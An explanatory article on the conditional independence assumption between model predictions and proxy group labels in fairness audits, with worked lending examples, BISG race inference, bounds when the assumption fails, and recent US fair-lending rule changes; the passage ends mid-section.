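# Conditional independence of predictions and proxy group labels given the true group in fairness auditing

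## Measuring disparities when the true group is unknown

A fairness audit compares how a model or other rule for sorting people treats different groups. The auditor chooses an attribute such as race or sex, splits the scored people into groups by that attribute, computes a rate for each group and reports the difference. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025), both agencies that buy risk-scoring tools and firms that file under anti-discrimination rules produce such audits.

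Auditors can easily calculate disparities when they know each person's group, but often they have to infer it from a name, an address or a photograph. Estimating rates for the true groups from rates for the inferred groups requires an assumption about how errors in the inferred labels relate to the model's predictions. The usual assumption is conditional independence, which means that within each true group, the inferred label and the model's prediction are statistically independent.

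### What the audit computes

Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on loan applications. The prediction, written Ŷ, is the model's output: 1 for approve, 0 for refuse. The outcome, Y, is the fact the model tries to predict: 1 if the applicant would repay, 0 if the applicant would default. The applicant's true group is A, which takes the value 1 or 0. (Notation varies. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, use Y for the lender's decision itself.) Three differences between the groups come up most often:

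- The demographic parity gap is the difference in approval rates, P(Ŷ=1 | A=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=0).
- The true positive rate gap is the same difference among applicants who would repay, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=0).
- The false positive rate gap is the same difference among applicants who would default, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A=0).

In a hypothetical example, a lender has 100 applicants from each group. In group 1, 60 would repay and the model approves 45 of them; it also approves 5 of the 40 who would default. In group 0, 80 would repay and the model approves 68 of them; it also approves 2 of the 20 who would default. The approval rates are 50% and 70%, a demographic parity gap of −20 percentage points. The true positive rates are 75% and 85%, a gap of −10 points. The false positive rates are 12.5% and 10%, a gap of +2.5 points. The gaps differ in size and sign, so an auditor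 has to state the metric along with the number. In credit, the true and false positive rate gaps are also harder to compute, because a lender learns Y only for the loans it makes.

All three are calculated the same way. The auditor takes the people who meet some condition, averages a function of prediction and outcome within each group, and subtracts one group's average from the other's. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023) give this general form in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*. For demographic parity there is no condition, so everyone is included. With more than two groups, an auditor can compare them pair by pair or, as Tomar does, report the largest rate minus the smallest.

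### Why the group is missing, and what stands in for it

In US consumer credit, the true group is unknown mainly for legal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Under *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender may not ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a credit transaction, with some exceptions. Mortgage lenders must collect race and ethnicity, and lenders to small businesses will have to do so under a CFPB rule with a compliance date of January 1, 2028. Any lender may also ask as part of a self-test of its own compliance, provided it tells applicants that they need not answer. Credit card and auto loan companies mostly fall outside these exceptions. As Chen and colleagues point out, they generally cannot ask about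 race even though they are forbidden to discriminate by it.

In other settings, the true group is unknown for more ordinary reasons. Tomar lists institutions that never collected the data, people who decline to give it and records that contradict each other. Privacy worries keep many organisations from asking, and surveying people later costs money and reaches only those who reply.

The auditor instead has a proxy label, written Ã, which may come from a person's name and address or from an image classifier, a program that guesses race or sex from a photograph. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) cites a loan-approval analysis that used race inferred from images as the benchmark for judging name-based guesses. Human annotators make similar guesses by eye, and Regulation B allows for this. A lender running a self-test must tell applicants,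 where applicable, that it will record certain information based on visual observation or surname if they do not provide it.

Randomised answers differ from all of these because the noise is deliberate. A survey might tell each respondent to roll a die in private and report their true group on a one to four, or the other group on a five or six. No single answer reveals a respondent's group with certainty, and the analyst knows from the design that the error rate is one third.

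### Guessing race from a name and an address

The standard proxy for race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It produces a probability for each race rather than a single label. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to race r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all races r′. The first factor, P(r | s), is the share of people with that surname who belong to race r, which the US Census Bureau publishes for common surnames. The second, P(g | r), is the share of all members of race r who live in area g.

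Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group 1 and the other 60% to group 0. Suppose also that 3 in every 1,000 members of group 1 live in the applicant's neighbourhood, compared with 1 in every 1,000 members of group 0. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood proportions gives 0.4 × 0.003 = 0.0012 for group 1 and 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for group 0. These products sum to 0.0018. The probability that the applicant belongs to group 1 is therefore 0.0012 ÷ 0.0018, or two thirds, up from 40% based on surname alone.

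An extension called BIFSG adds the first name by multiplying each product by P(f | r), the frequency of first name f within race r. If the applicant's first name is twice as common in group 0 as in group 1, the probability falls back to one half.

The formula holds only if surname and place of residence are independent within each race. Xin and colleagues say this is often implausible because relatives who share a surname may live near one another. This assumption concerns the names and addresses used to build the proxy, and an auditor needs a separate assumption about how the proxy label relates to the model's predictions.

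The auditor can turn a probability into a label by picking a cut-off. With a 50% cut-off, the applicant with a probability of two thirds counts as a member of group 1, but with an 80% cut-off the same applicant gets no label and drops out of the audit. The auditor can also skip the label and weight each applicant by the probability.

Zhang (2018), in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, compared several methods on mortgage data, where lenders record race. BISG predicted race better than surname alone, geography alone or a simpler combination of the two. Group totals based on BISG can still be wrong. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *lBISG*, assigned every registered voter in Florida the most likely race according to BISG and compared the results with self-reports. The labels overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated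 the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the two shares by only 1.4 and 0.8 points.

BISG also needs data that few countries have. Even in the United States, the surname tables cover only names that appear at least 100 times in the census, so the method relies on the address alone for someone with a rarer name. Chasalow and colleagues propose replacing the tables with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can generate.

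### Who relies on proxy audits, and where the rules stand

The best-known user of race proxies is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). It explained in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* that fair-lending analysis of products other than mortgages requires information on race, which those lenders generally may not collect. Race proxies were used in a series of auto-lending cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013 and ran until 2016. According to Chen and colleagues, $98 million was at stake in the best-known case. Critics questioned whether guesses about race could justify such large actions, and researchers have since found that proxy audits can overstate or understate a disparity.

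Companies and insurance regulators have taken up the same tools. Meta settled a US government housing discrimination suit in 2022 by agreeing to build a system to measure and reduce racial disparities in ad delivery. Elzayn and colleagues report that Meta had also begun to survey users willing to disclose their demographics. In insurance, Xin and colleagues, writing in early 2026, point to Colorado's draft testing framework under its law SB21-169 and to New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7. Both allow for inferring race where insurers have no direct record of it.

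The federal position on credit discrimination changed sharply in 2026. Regulation B had long recognised disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral policy can be unlawful if it falls disproportionately on a protected group and lacks a legitimate justification. Disparate-impact claims rely on statistical gaps between groups. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22 and effective July 21, the CFPB concluded that ECOA does not authorise such claims. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the fair-housing groups and analytics firms that sued in May did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and that briefing runs until January 12, 2027. Two more organisations sued in Massachusetts on October 29, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The Federal Trade Commission has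 also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

Some legal routes for challenging lending disparities remain. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act permits disparate-impact claims, but that law covers housing, and mortgage lenders mostly record race already. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The CFPB's changes removed the main federal use of proxy audits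 in auto and card lending but kept the general ban on asking applicants about race, so a state regulator, or a lender checking its own model, still has to infer it.

### Error rates and the make-up of the proxy groups

A single invented population is enough to show what the guessing does. A lender receives 10,000 applications, 3,000 from group 1 and 7,000 from group 0. The proxy labels 80% of group 1 and 90% of group 0 correctly. Statisticians call the resulting table a confusion matrix:

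| | Labelled 1 | Labelled 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True group 1 | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 |
| True group 0 | 700 | 6,300 | 7,000 |
| Total | 3,100 | 6,900 | 10,000 |

The rows show the proxy's error rates. It mislabels 600 of the 3,000 members of group 1, so P(Ã=0 | A=1) is 20%, and 700 of the 7,000 members of group 0, so P(Ã=1 | A=0) is 10%. The columns show the composition of each proxy group. Of the 3,100 people with label 1, 2,400 belong to group 1, so P(A=1 | Ã=1) is about 77%, and about 23% belong to group 0. Of the 6,900 people with label 0, about 91% belong to group 0 and 9% to group 1.

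It is easy to confuse the two, and they behave differently. Error rates describe the proxy's performance on each true group. Composition depends on those rates and also on how large the groups are. If p is the share of group 1 in the population, then with this proxy

P(A=1 | Ã=1) = 0.8p ÷ (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)).

At p = 0.3 this gives the 77% in the table. If the same proxy, with the same error rates, is applied to a population in which only 300 of the 10,000 applicants belong to group 1, it labels 240 of those 300 correctly but also gives label 1 to 970 members of group 0. Only about 20% of the people with label 1 then belong to group 1, yet overall accuracy rises from 87% to almost 90%. Xin and colleagues warn that a proxy that looks accurate overall can still misrepresent the groups an audit compares.

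An auditor who sees only the labels computes the observed gap, which is the difference in approval rates between the 3,100 people with label 1 and the 6,900 with label 0. The true gap is the difference in approval rates between the 3,000 members of group 1 and the 7,000 members of group 0. The confusion matrix shows how many people are mislabeled, but not how the model treated them. The 600 members of group 1 with label 0 might have been approved at the same rate as the 2,400 with label 1, or at a much higher rate, and the matrix would be the same.

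## What the assumption says and when it is plausible

The independence assumption concerns how the proxy's errors divide between the people a model approves and the people it refuses. Suppose the lender's model approves half of group 1, or 1,500 of its 3,000 applicants. The proxy mislabels 600 of the 3,000. If the assumption holds, it mislabels the same proportion of the approved as of the refused:

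| Group 1 | Mislabelled among 1,500 approved | Mislabelled among 1,500 refused |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption holds | 300 (20%) | 300 (20%) |
| Assumption fails | 450 (30%) | 150 (10%) |

Both rows contain 600 errors, so both fit the same confusion matrix.

### The definition

Formally, the assumption is that

P(Ã=ã | Ŷ=k, A=a) = P(Ã=ã | A=a)

for every label ã, every prediction k and every true group a. Statisticians write this as Ŷ ⊥ Ã | A, where ⊥ stands for "is independent of" and the vertical bar for "given". Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, express it with one table of error rates for each possible prediction. In the lending example there would be one table for approved applicants and one for refused applicants, and the assumption holds when the two are identical.

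If the proxy mislabels approved and refused members of a group at the same rate, then the model approves mislabelled and correctly labelled members at the same rate, and the converse also holds. In the first row of the table, the model approves 300 of the 600 mislabelled applicants and 1,200 of the 2,400 correctly labelled ones, which is 50% of each. In the second row, it approves 75% of the mislabelled applicants and about 44% of the rest. It is often easier to judge whether the approval rates are equal than whether the mislabelling rates are. An auditor who makes the assumption has to believe that a member of group 1 whose name and address suggest group 0 has the same chance of a loan as any other member of group 1.

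The idea is older than fairness auditing, and epidemiologists call it non-differential misclassification. If a study of lung disease records some smokers as non-smokers, the misclassification is non-differential when it is equally common among patients and healthy people. It is differential if, say, patients report past smoking more fully because they search their memories harder. In a fairness audit, the true group corresponds to smoking and the model's decision to disease. Xin and colleagues connect their work on race proxies to this literature.

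The assumption does not require an accurate proxy. Labels assigned by coin toss satisfy it perfectly, though they are useless for an audit. A very accurate proxy can violate it: if the proxy mislabels only 30 of the 3,000 members of group 1, but all 30 are people the model approved, the errors depend on the decision. (High accuracy does limit the damage, because there are few errors to begin with.)

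The proxy's error rates can also differ between the true groups. The proxy in the example mislabels 20% of group 1 and 10% of group 0, and the assumption can still hold within each group.

Even when the assumption holds, Ŷ and Ã are usually related in the population as a whole, although they are independent within each true group. Suppose the model approves 70% of group 0 and the assumption holds in both groups. The approval rate is then about 55% among people with label 1 and 68% among people with label 0, because the two labels cover different mixtures of the true groups.

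### A version for each metric

The condition Ŷ ⊥ Ã | A is the one an auditor needs for demographic parity. Other metrics look at narrower sets of people, and the condition changes with them:

- For the true and false positive rate gaps, it is Ŷ ⊥ Ã | A, Y. Among members of group 1 who would repay, the proxy mislabels the approved and the refused equally often, and the same is true among those who would default.
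- For gaps in predictive values, it is Y ⊥ Ã | A, Ŷ. A predictive value is the share of people with a given prediction who turn out a certain way, such as the share of approved applicants who would repay. Among approved members of group 1, the proxy has to mislabel those who would repay and those who would default equally often, and likewise among refused members.

An auditor interested in the true positive rate alone needs the error-rate version only for applicants who would repay.

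The error-rate version is prominent in research on correcting models. In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) studied a standard method that adjusts a trained model's decisions until the true and false positive rates match across groups. In their setting, the method learns its adjustments from noisy group labels and then applies them using the true ones. If the error-rate version holds and the labels are not too noisy, the adjustment never widens the gap between groups in either rate. They also found counterexamples in which the adjustment widened a gap when the assumption was only moderately violated.

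The error-rate version can hold when the demographic parity version fails. For example, a perfect predictor approves exactly the 1,800 members of group 1 who would repay and refuses the 1,200 who would default. Suppose the proxy correctly labels 90% of those who would repay but only 65% of those who would default, or 2,400 of the 3,000 overall. Everyone who would repay is approved and everyone who would default is refused, whatever their label. Within each of these two sets of people, the label therefore carries no information about the decision, and the error-rate version holds. But the proxy mislabels 10% of approved applicants and 35% of refused ones, so the demographic parity version fails.

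The demographic parity version can also hold when the error-rate version fails. Suppose the proxy gives label 1 to half of the approved members of group 1 and half of the refused members, and label 0 to the rest, so the demographic parity version holds. Now suppose everyone in the group would repay except the refused applicants with label 0. Among those who would repay, all of the refused applicants have label 1 but only half of the approved applicants do, so the error-rate version fails.

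The stronger condition (Y, Ŷ) ⊥ Ã | A implies all three versions. Outcome and decision divide each true group into four cells: approved and would repay, refused and would repay, approved and would default, and refused and would default. Under this condition, the proxy's error rate is the same in all four cells of a group. Merging cells with equal error rates does not change the rate, so approved and refused applicants in that group also have the same error rate overall, which gives the demographic parity version. The other two versions follow because they compare individual cells. One compares approved and refused applicants with the same outcome, and the other compares applicants with different outcomes who received the same decision.

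An auditor can also argue for the joint condition in two steps, by showing that Y ⊥ Ã | A and that Ŷ ⊥ Ã | A, Y. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) splits a similar condition this way, with surnames in place of labels. In its lending example, the first step is a claim about applicants, that creditworthiness is unrelated to surname among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded characteristics. The second is a claim about the lender, that its decisions are unrelated to surname among such people who are also equally creditworthy.

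Assuming both the error-rate and the predictive-value versions usually amounts to assuming the joint condition. Under both versions, the proxy's error rate within a true group cannot change with the decision when the outcome is fixed, or with the outcome when the decision is fixed. If all four combinations of decision and outcome contain people, the error rate must therefore be the same in all four. This argument does not apply to a perfect predictor, because two of the combinations are empty.

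### Rankings and guessed covariates

Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information*, extended the assumption to systems that produce a ranked list instead of a yes-or-no decision. If S is the score that determines a person's rank, the condition is S ⊥ Ã | A. In a ranking of job applicants by sex, for example, the men whom the proxy labels as women must be spread evenly across the men's scores. This is stronger than the condition for a yes-or-no decision, which only requires the proxy's error rates to match on the two sides of one cut-off. Ranking metrics need the stronger form because they often give extra weight to the top places.

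Ghazimatin and colleagues checked the condition on two datasets that included the true group. One was a ranking of more than 209,000 Goodreads authors by number of fans, with sex guessed from first names. The other was a ranking of about 2,900 English and German footballers by market value, with nationality guessed from surnames. Across repeated random splits of the data, their tests never rejected independence at the 5% level. However, they counted a rejection only when the test rejected independence in both true groups, while the assumption requires independence in each. They would therefore have missed a dependence confined to the female authors or to the German players.

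The same kind of condition appears when an auditor knows the group but has to guess something else. Prost, Awasthi and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates*, discuss a model that flags toxic online comments. An auditor wants to compare comments about different groups on the same topic, but has to use a classifier to guess the topic. Suppose that, given the true topic and the group, the model's output is independent of the guessed topic. If at most a share p of the comments assigned to the topic are really about something else, the measured gap is off by at most 2p. Prost and colleagues consider guessed groups a harder problem, for which accuracy guarantees need strong independence assumptions.

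### Where the independence could come from

A causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, helps to show when the assumption is reasonable. One path runs from the true group to the proxy label. For example, race is associated with surname and place of residence, which the proxy converts into a label. Another path runs from the true group to the prediction, perhaps through differences in income that past discrimination helped to create. If nothing else connects the label and the prediction, they are independent among people of the same true group.

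The assumption can fail when something other than the true group links the proxy label to the prediction, such as an input that the proxy and the model share, a common cause, or a direct effect of the proxy label on the prediction.

The error-rate version also holds the outcome fixed, which can remove or create a connection between the label and the decision. With the perfect predictor, the two were connected only through repayment, so comparing people with the same outcome removed the connection. Holding the outcome fixed creates a connection if repayment depends both on something that affects the label and on something else that affects the decision. Among people who repay, those who lack one of these advantages are more likely to have the other, so the label becomes informative about the decision.

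The assumption holds most clearly under randomised response. The die in the survey described earlier has no connection with a respondent's income, the lender's decision or the eventual outcome, so even the joint condition holds by design. This depends on respondents following the instructions. If people who fear being refused a loan ignore the die and report whichever group seems safer, their errors are no longer random. The assumption also requires the lender to keep the answers out of the model.

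Adding random noise to a proxy that already violates the assumption does not make the proxy satisfy it. Zhu and colleagues propose randomly flipping some of a proxy's labels to protect privacy. In the second row of the table at the start of this section, the proxy mislabels 30% of approved and 10% of refused applicants. If the auditor flips each label with a probability of 40%, the error rates become 46% and 42%. The difference falls from 20 to 4 percentage points, but the labels also carry less information about the true group.

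The assumption is less certain to hold when human annotators supply the group labels. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern point out that most machine-learning research on crowdsourcing assumes that a worker's chance of error depends only on the true answer. Applied to group labels, this means that annotators mislabel all members of a group with the same probability, and the independence assumption follows. But some faces are harder to classify than others, and some photographs are of lower quality. If clothing influences an annotator's guess and also reflects income, the errors will be related to a lender's decisions. An auditor would therefore need some reason to think the crowdsourcing assumption holds for the people and photographs at hand.

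A third possibility is that the proxy and the model use unrelated features. The 2019 paper gives the example of a proxy that infers sex from height and a model that infers aptitude for a job from grades. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) call the independence assumption restrictive in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, but expect it to hold when the features are independent given the true group and the outcome. This is a much stronger condition than using different features. If childhood nutrition affects both height and grades, for example, the two are still related within each sex.

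### Surname and income

A footnote in the 2019 paper gives the example closest to a lending audit. Awasthi and colleagues write that independence seems "very plausible" if an auditor predicts race from surname and a lender predicts creditworthiness from income. The proxy and the model share no inputs. Independence therefore depends on whether surname and income are related among people of the same race.

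McCartan and colleagues explain why surname may be related to income and location even among people of the same race. Among White people, the surname Smith reveals little about where someone lives or how much they earn. Among Asian people, the surname Gupta points towards a higher income and a home in the eastern United States. The census category "Asian" includes people of Chinese, Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean and Japanese origin, whose surnames and average incomes differ. National origin is therefore a common cause of surname and income within the category.

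The assumption fails only if the proxy's errors also vary with national origin. They probably do, because many Filipino families have Spanish surnames, which a proxy may label Hispanic. As an invented example, suppose a lender has 500 applicants of Indian origin and 500 of Filipino origin. The proxy labels 95% of the first group and 60% of the second as Asian, and the model approves 80% of the first and 60% of the second. Within each group, the label and the decision are independent. The model approves 560 of the 775 applicants labeled Asian, or 72%, and 140 of the 225 others, or 62%. The assumption therefore fails for Asian applicants as a whole, even though it holds within each national origin.

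The assumption can fail even when the outcome is held fixed. Among Asian applicants who would repay, surname still predicts income, and a model based on income still gives better scores to those with higher incomes.

Surnames can also carry information about class. If a Hispanic woman marries a White man and takes his surname, the proxy may label her White, and her household's finances may differ from those of other Hispanic applicants.

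This problem is more serious for some groups and outcomes than for others. McCartan and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that, among White voters in one area, people named Smith and people named Thomas are equally likely to join a given party. Even where national origin matters, they expect comparing people of the same race to remove much of the association between surname and outcome. They also suggest using surnames to sort people into finer ethnic groups, so that the assumption has to hold only within each group. An auditor could do this for Asian applicants if surnames distinguish the finer groups well enough and each group contains enough people.

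### Other connections between the label and the prediction

The most common proxies use addresses as well as surnames, and many models also use location. In the earlier BISG example, the applicant had a two-thirds probability of belonging to group 1. If they moved to an area where group 0 was over-represented by three to one, that probability would fall to 18%. With a 50% cut-off, the move alone would change the label from 1 to 0. If the model also uses postcode, the move may change the prediction as well.

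Xin and colleagues studied data with this overlap built in. They assigned each of about 1.85 million North Carolina voters the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Any racial difference in these premiums therefore had to come from ZIP code, age or sex. They then inferred race from names and ZIP-level census data and compared it with the race voters had reported. The labelling errors varied with the racial make-up and economic conditions of the ZIP code, and they remained related to premiums after adjustment for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment. The gap in premiums between people labelled Black and people labelled White was twice what it would have been if the errors had been unrelated to price within each race. Actual premiums also depend on driving record and credit, so the overlap could be weaker in a real audit.

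A proxy that classifies images can also share inputs with the model. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues audited a model that predicted whether a person in a photograph was smiling, using a proxy that inferred sex from the same photograph, so poor lighting could affect both. An accurate proxy does not prevent this problem. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues construct a case in which the model has no true positive rate gap, but the most accurate possible group classifier, whose features include the one the model uses, gives the largest possible estimated gap.

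Even without postcode in the model, the assumption fails if neighbourhood wealth still connects the label with the prediction. A member of group 1 who lives in a wealthy area populated mostly by group 0 is more likely than other members to receive label 0, and probably has a higher income and more savings, which the model uses. Within group 1, the people with label 0 will then have a higher approval rate than the rest.

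The decision-maker's judgement can also create this connection. McCartan and colleagues describe a manager who reads job applications on paper and does not know the applicants' race, but may be influenced by their names or addresses. A name that leads the proxy to label someone as Black may also lead the manager to think that the person is Black. Two Black applicants with equal qualifications may then receive different decisions because only one has a name that the manager associates with Black people. The assumption then fails because of the discrimination that an auditor might be looking for. If the manager reviews anonymised applications, this connection disappears. A similar problem arises in studies of voter turnout if campaigns use surnames to decide whom to contact.

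Developers sometimes make predictions depend on proxy labels on purpose, by training a model to treat the proxy groups equally. *Proxy Fairness* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2018) started with a trained classifier and added a separate amount to its score for each proxy group, choosing the amounts to improve a fairness metric. Two people with identical features and the same true group can receive different scores because their proxy labels differ.

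In the lending example, the model initially approves 55% of people with label 1 and 68% of people with label 0. Suppose the lender closes this gap by approving another 426 people with label 1, chosen at random from those it had refused. About 363 of them belong to group 1 and 63 to group 0. The approval rate is now 68% for both labels, so an audit based on labels finds no disparity. But the model approves 62% of group 1 and 71% of group 0. Within group 1, it approves 65% of people with label 1 and 50% of people with label 0, so the independence assumption no longer holds. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives a general proof that predictions can be independent of the inferred group and still depend on the true one.

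Training on proxy groups can still benefit the true groups. Here it shrinks the true gap from 20 points to about 9. Gupta and colleagues found similar partial gains in a system that recommends local businesses. They wanted the rate of positive predictions to match the actual rate for small, medium and large businesses, and used the number of user-uploaded photos as a proxy for size. The average error across the true size groups fell from 9.3 to 6.6 percentage points. It is difficult to check the result with the same proxy labels used in training. A different proxy helps only if its errors are unrelated to those of the training proxy, which is unlikely if both are based on surnames.

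### Self-reported and perceived groups

Whether the assumption is plausible also depends on what the auditor means by the true group. Race can mean the category a person chooses on a form or the category other people place them in, and these sometimes differ.

Suppose loan officers meet applicants in person and favour those they perceive as White, while annotators label applicants' race from photographs. One applicant describes herself as Black, but most people who see her take her to be White, including the annotators and her loan officer. If the true group is self-reported race, the assumption fails because her label is wrong for the same reason that she received better treatment. If the true group is perceived race, her label is correct, so this link between labelling error and treatment disappears.

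Using perceived race as the true group does not make every proxy suitable. Annotators may perceive an applicant's race differently from the loan officer, and a surname proxy can still make errors related to income. The choice between perceived and self-reported race also changes what the audit measures. Disparities by perceived race are closer to how officers respond to the applicants they meet, while disparities by self-reported race describe how people who identify with each group fare.

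There is little direct evidence on how much the definition of race matters. Xin and colleagues review two analyses of mortgage data in which proxies overstated disparities compared with self-reported race, and an analysis of loan approvals in which proxies understated them compared with race inferred from images. The definition of race cannot fully explain the difference, because the studies used different data and another mortgage analysis also found understated disparities.

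The proxy's error rates also depend on how the true group is defined. Auditors can use voter files, such as those in Florida and North Carolina, to measure how often a proxy disagrees with self-reported race. An auditor who wants to estimate disparities by perceived race would need error rates measured against perceived race.

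## Why proxy-group rates cannot be converted to true-group rates without it

Each proxy group is a mixture of people from the true groups, and its approval rate is an average over that mixture:

P(Ŷ=1 | Ã=ã) = Σ P(A=a | Ã=ã) × P(Ŷ=1 | A=a, Ã=ã),

where the sum runs over the true groups a. This mixing identity follows from the basic rules of probability, so it holds for every model and every proxy. The first factor is the composition of the proxy group. The second is the approval rate among members of true group a who have label ã. An auditor can often learn the composition, but without true group labels for the model's own applicants, the second factor is out of reach.

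### More unknowns than equations

The lender in the earlier example has 10,000 applicants, of whom 3,100 have label 1 and 6,900 have label 0. Suppose the model now approves 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 0, and the independence assumption holds. Among people with label 1, it approves 960 of the 2,400 members of group 1 and 420 of the 700 members of group 0, which is 1,380 out of 3,100, or 44.5%. Among people with label 0, it approves 240 of the 600 members of group 1 and 3,780 of the 6,300 members of group 0, which is 4,020 out of 6,900, or 58.3%.

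The auditor sees only the 44.5% and the 58.3%. Write r(a, ã) for the approval rate among members of group a with label ã. If the auditor also knows the composition of the proxy groups, the mixing identity gives two equations:

44.5% = 0.774 × r(1,1) + 0.226 × r(0,1)

58.3% = 0.087 × r(1,0) + 0.913 × r(0,0)

Each true group can have a different approval rate under each proxy label, so two groups give two equations with four unknowns, and five racial categories would give five equations with 25 unknowns.

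Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) count the missing information another way in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. Their auditor has one file of decisions and proxies and a separate file of proxies and true groups. For each proxy value, a two-by-two table of group against decision has four unknown cells. The files supply the row and column totals, which give only three independent constraints, so one unknown remains. Adding applicants to either file makes the totals more precise but does not determine the cells.

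The independence assumption removes the label from the second factor. If members of group 1 have the same chance of approval whichever label they carry, then r(1,1) and r(1,0) are both equal to the group's overall approval rate, r(1), and likewise for group 0:

44.5% = 0.774 × r(1) + 0.226 × r(0)

58.3% = 0.087 × r(1) + 0.913 × r(0)

Two equations now have two unknowns. Subtracting the second from the first gives

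−13.7 points = (0.774 − 0.087) × [r(1) − r(0)].

The number in round brackets, 0.687, is the attenuation factor γ. Dividing the observed gap by γ gives the true gap of −20 points, and substituting that into either equation gives approval rates of 40% and 60%.

With more groups, the auditor solves a larger system of the same kind. If M is the table of compositions, with one row for each label and one column for each true group, then the observed rates equal M times the true rates, and the true rates equal the inverse of M times the observed rates. Epidemiologists have used a similar correction, called the "matrix method", since 1977 (Nouri, Zare and Ayatollahi, 2013, *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*). It starts from the error rates instead of the composition.

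The conversion therefore rests on three premises:

1. **Independence.** Within each true group, the model approves people at the same rate whatever their label.
2. **Known composition.** The auditor knows what share of each proxy group belongs to each true group, in the population under audit.
3. **Invertibility.** The equations have a single solution. With two groups, this means that the proxy does better or worse than chance.

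Given all three, the true rates are identified, which means that the available data and the stated assumptions determine them.

### Without independence

It is easiest to see what independence contributes by counting people. The model approves 5,400 applicants in all. Suppose x of them belong to group 1. The proxy gives label 1 to 80% of group 1 and 10% of group 0, so if those rates apply to approved applicants,

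0.8x + 0.1(5,400 − x) = 1,380.

The solution is x = 1,200, or 40% of group 1. But the 80% and the 10% are averages over everyone in each group. An auditor may have measured them on a voter file, which contains no loan decisions. Independence allows the auditor to apply these averages to the approved applicants.

Suppose instead that approved members of group 1 tend to live in wealthier areas, and that the proxy correctly labels only 70% of them. The equation becomes 0.7x + 0.1(5,400 − x) = 1,380, so x = 1,400. The model then approves 46.7% of group 1 and 57.1% of group 0, a gap of −10.5 points. To keep its overall error rate for group 1 at 20%, the proxy must correctly label about 89% of the group's refused members, which is quite possible. This population has the same confusion matrix and the same approval rates for both labels as the original one. An auditor who assumed independence would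 therefore report a gap of 20 points in both cases, which is nearly twice the true gap in the second.

To find how far the true value could be from −20 points, we can bound the number of group 1 members the model approved. Of the 3,100 people with label 1, 2,400 belong to group 1 and the model approved 1,380. These numbers add up to 3,780, which is 680 more than 3,100, so at least 680 people must be both in group 1 and approved. At most, all 1,380 approved people belong to group 1. Of the 6,900 people with label 0, 600 belong to group 1 and the model approved 4,020. These add up to less than 6,900, so the overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 600. Across both labels, the model approved between 680 and 1,980 members of group 1.

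| Approved members of group 1 | Approval rate, group 1 | Approval rate, group 0 | True gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 680 (smallest possible) | 22.7% | 67.4% | −44.8 |
| 1,200 (independence holds) | 40.0% | 60.0% | −20.0 |
| 1,400 | 46.7% | 57.1% | −10.5 |
| 1,620 | 54.0% | 54.0% | 0 |
| 1,980 (largest possible) | 66.0% | 48.9% | +17.1 |

Every row is consistent with the information the auditor has, including the confusion matrix. The true gap could therefore be more than twice as large as the one the auditor would report, it could be zero, or it could favour group 1.

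Both ends of the range require implausible behaviour. For the gap to be +17.1 points, the model must refuse all 700 members of group 0 whom the proxy mislabelled and approve all 600 mislabelled members of group 1. But shifting only 21 approvals from one group to the other changes the gap by a point, so even moderate departures from independence matter. Kallus and colleagues proved that limits calculated this way give the narrowest range the two files allow. Later papers, including *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* by Bharti, Yi and Sulam, derive worst cases for true and false positive rates.

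### Two populations that look the same

An auditor who does not know the proxy's error rates is even worse off. Awasthi and colleagues (2021) show this by constructing two populations with identical features, outcomes and predictions. They measure the gap in true positive rates, which depends only on people with a positive outcome.

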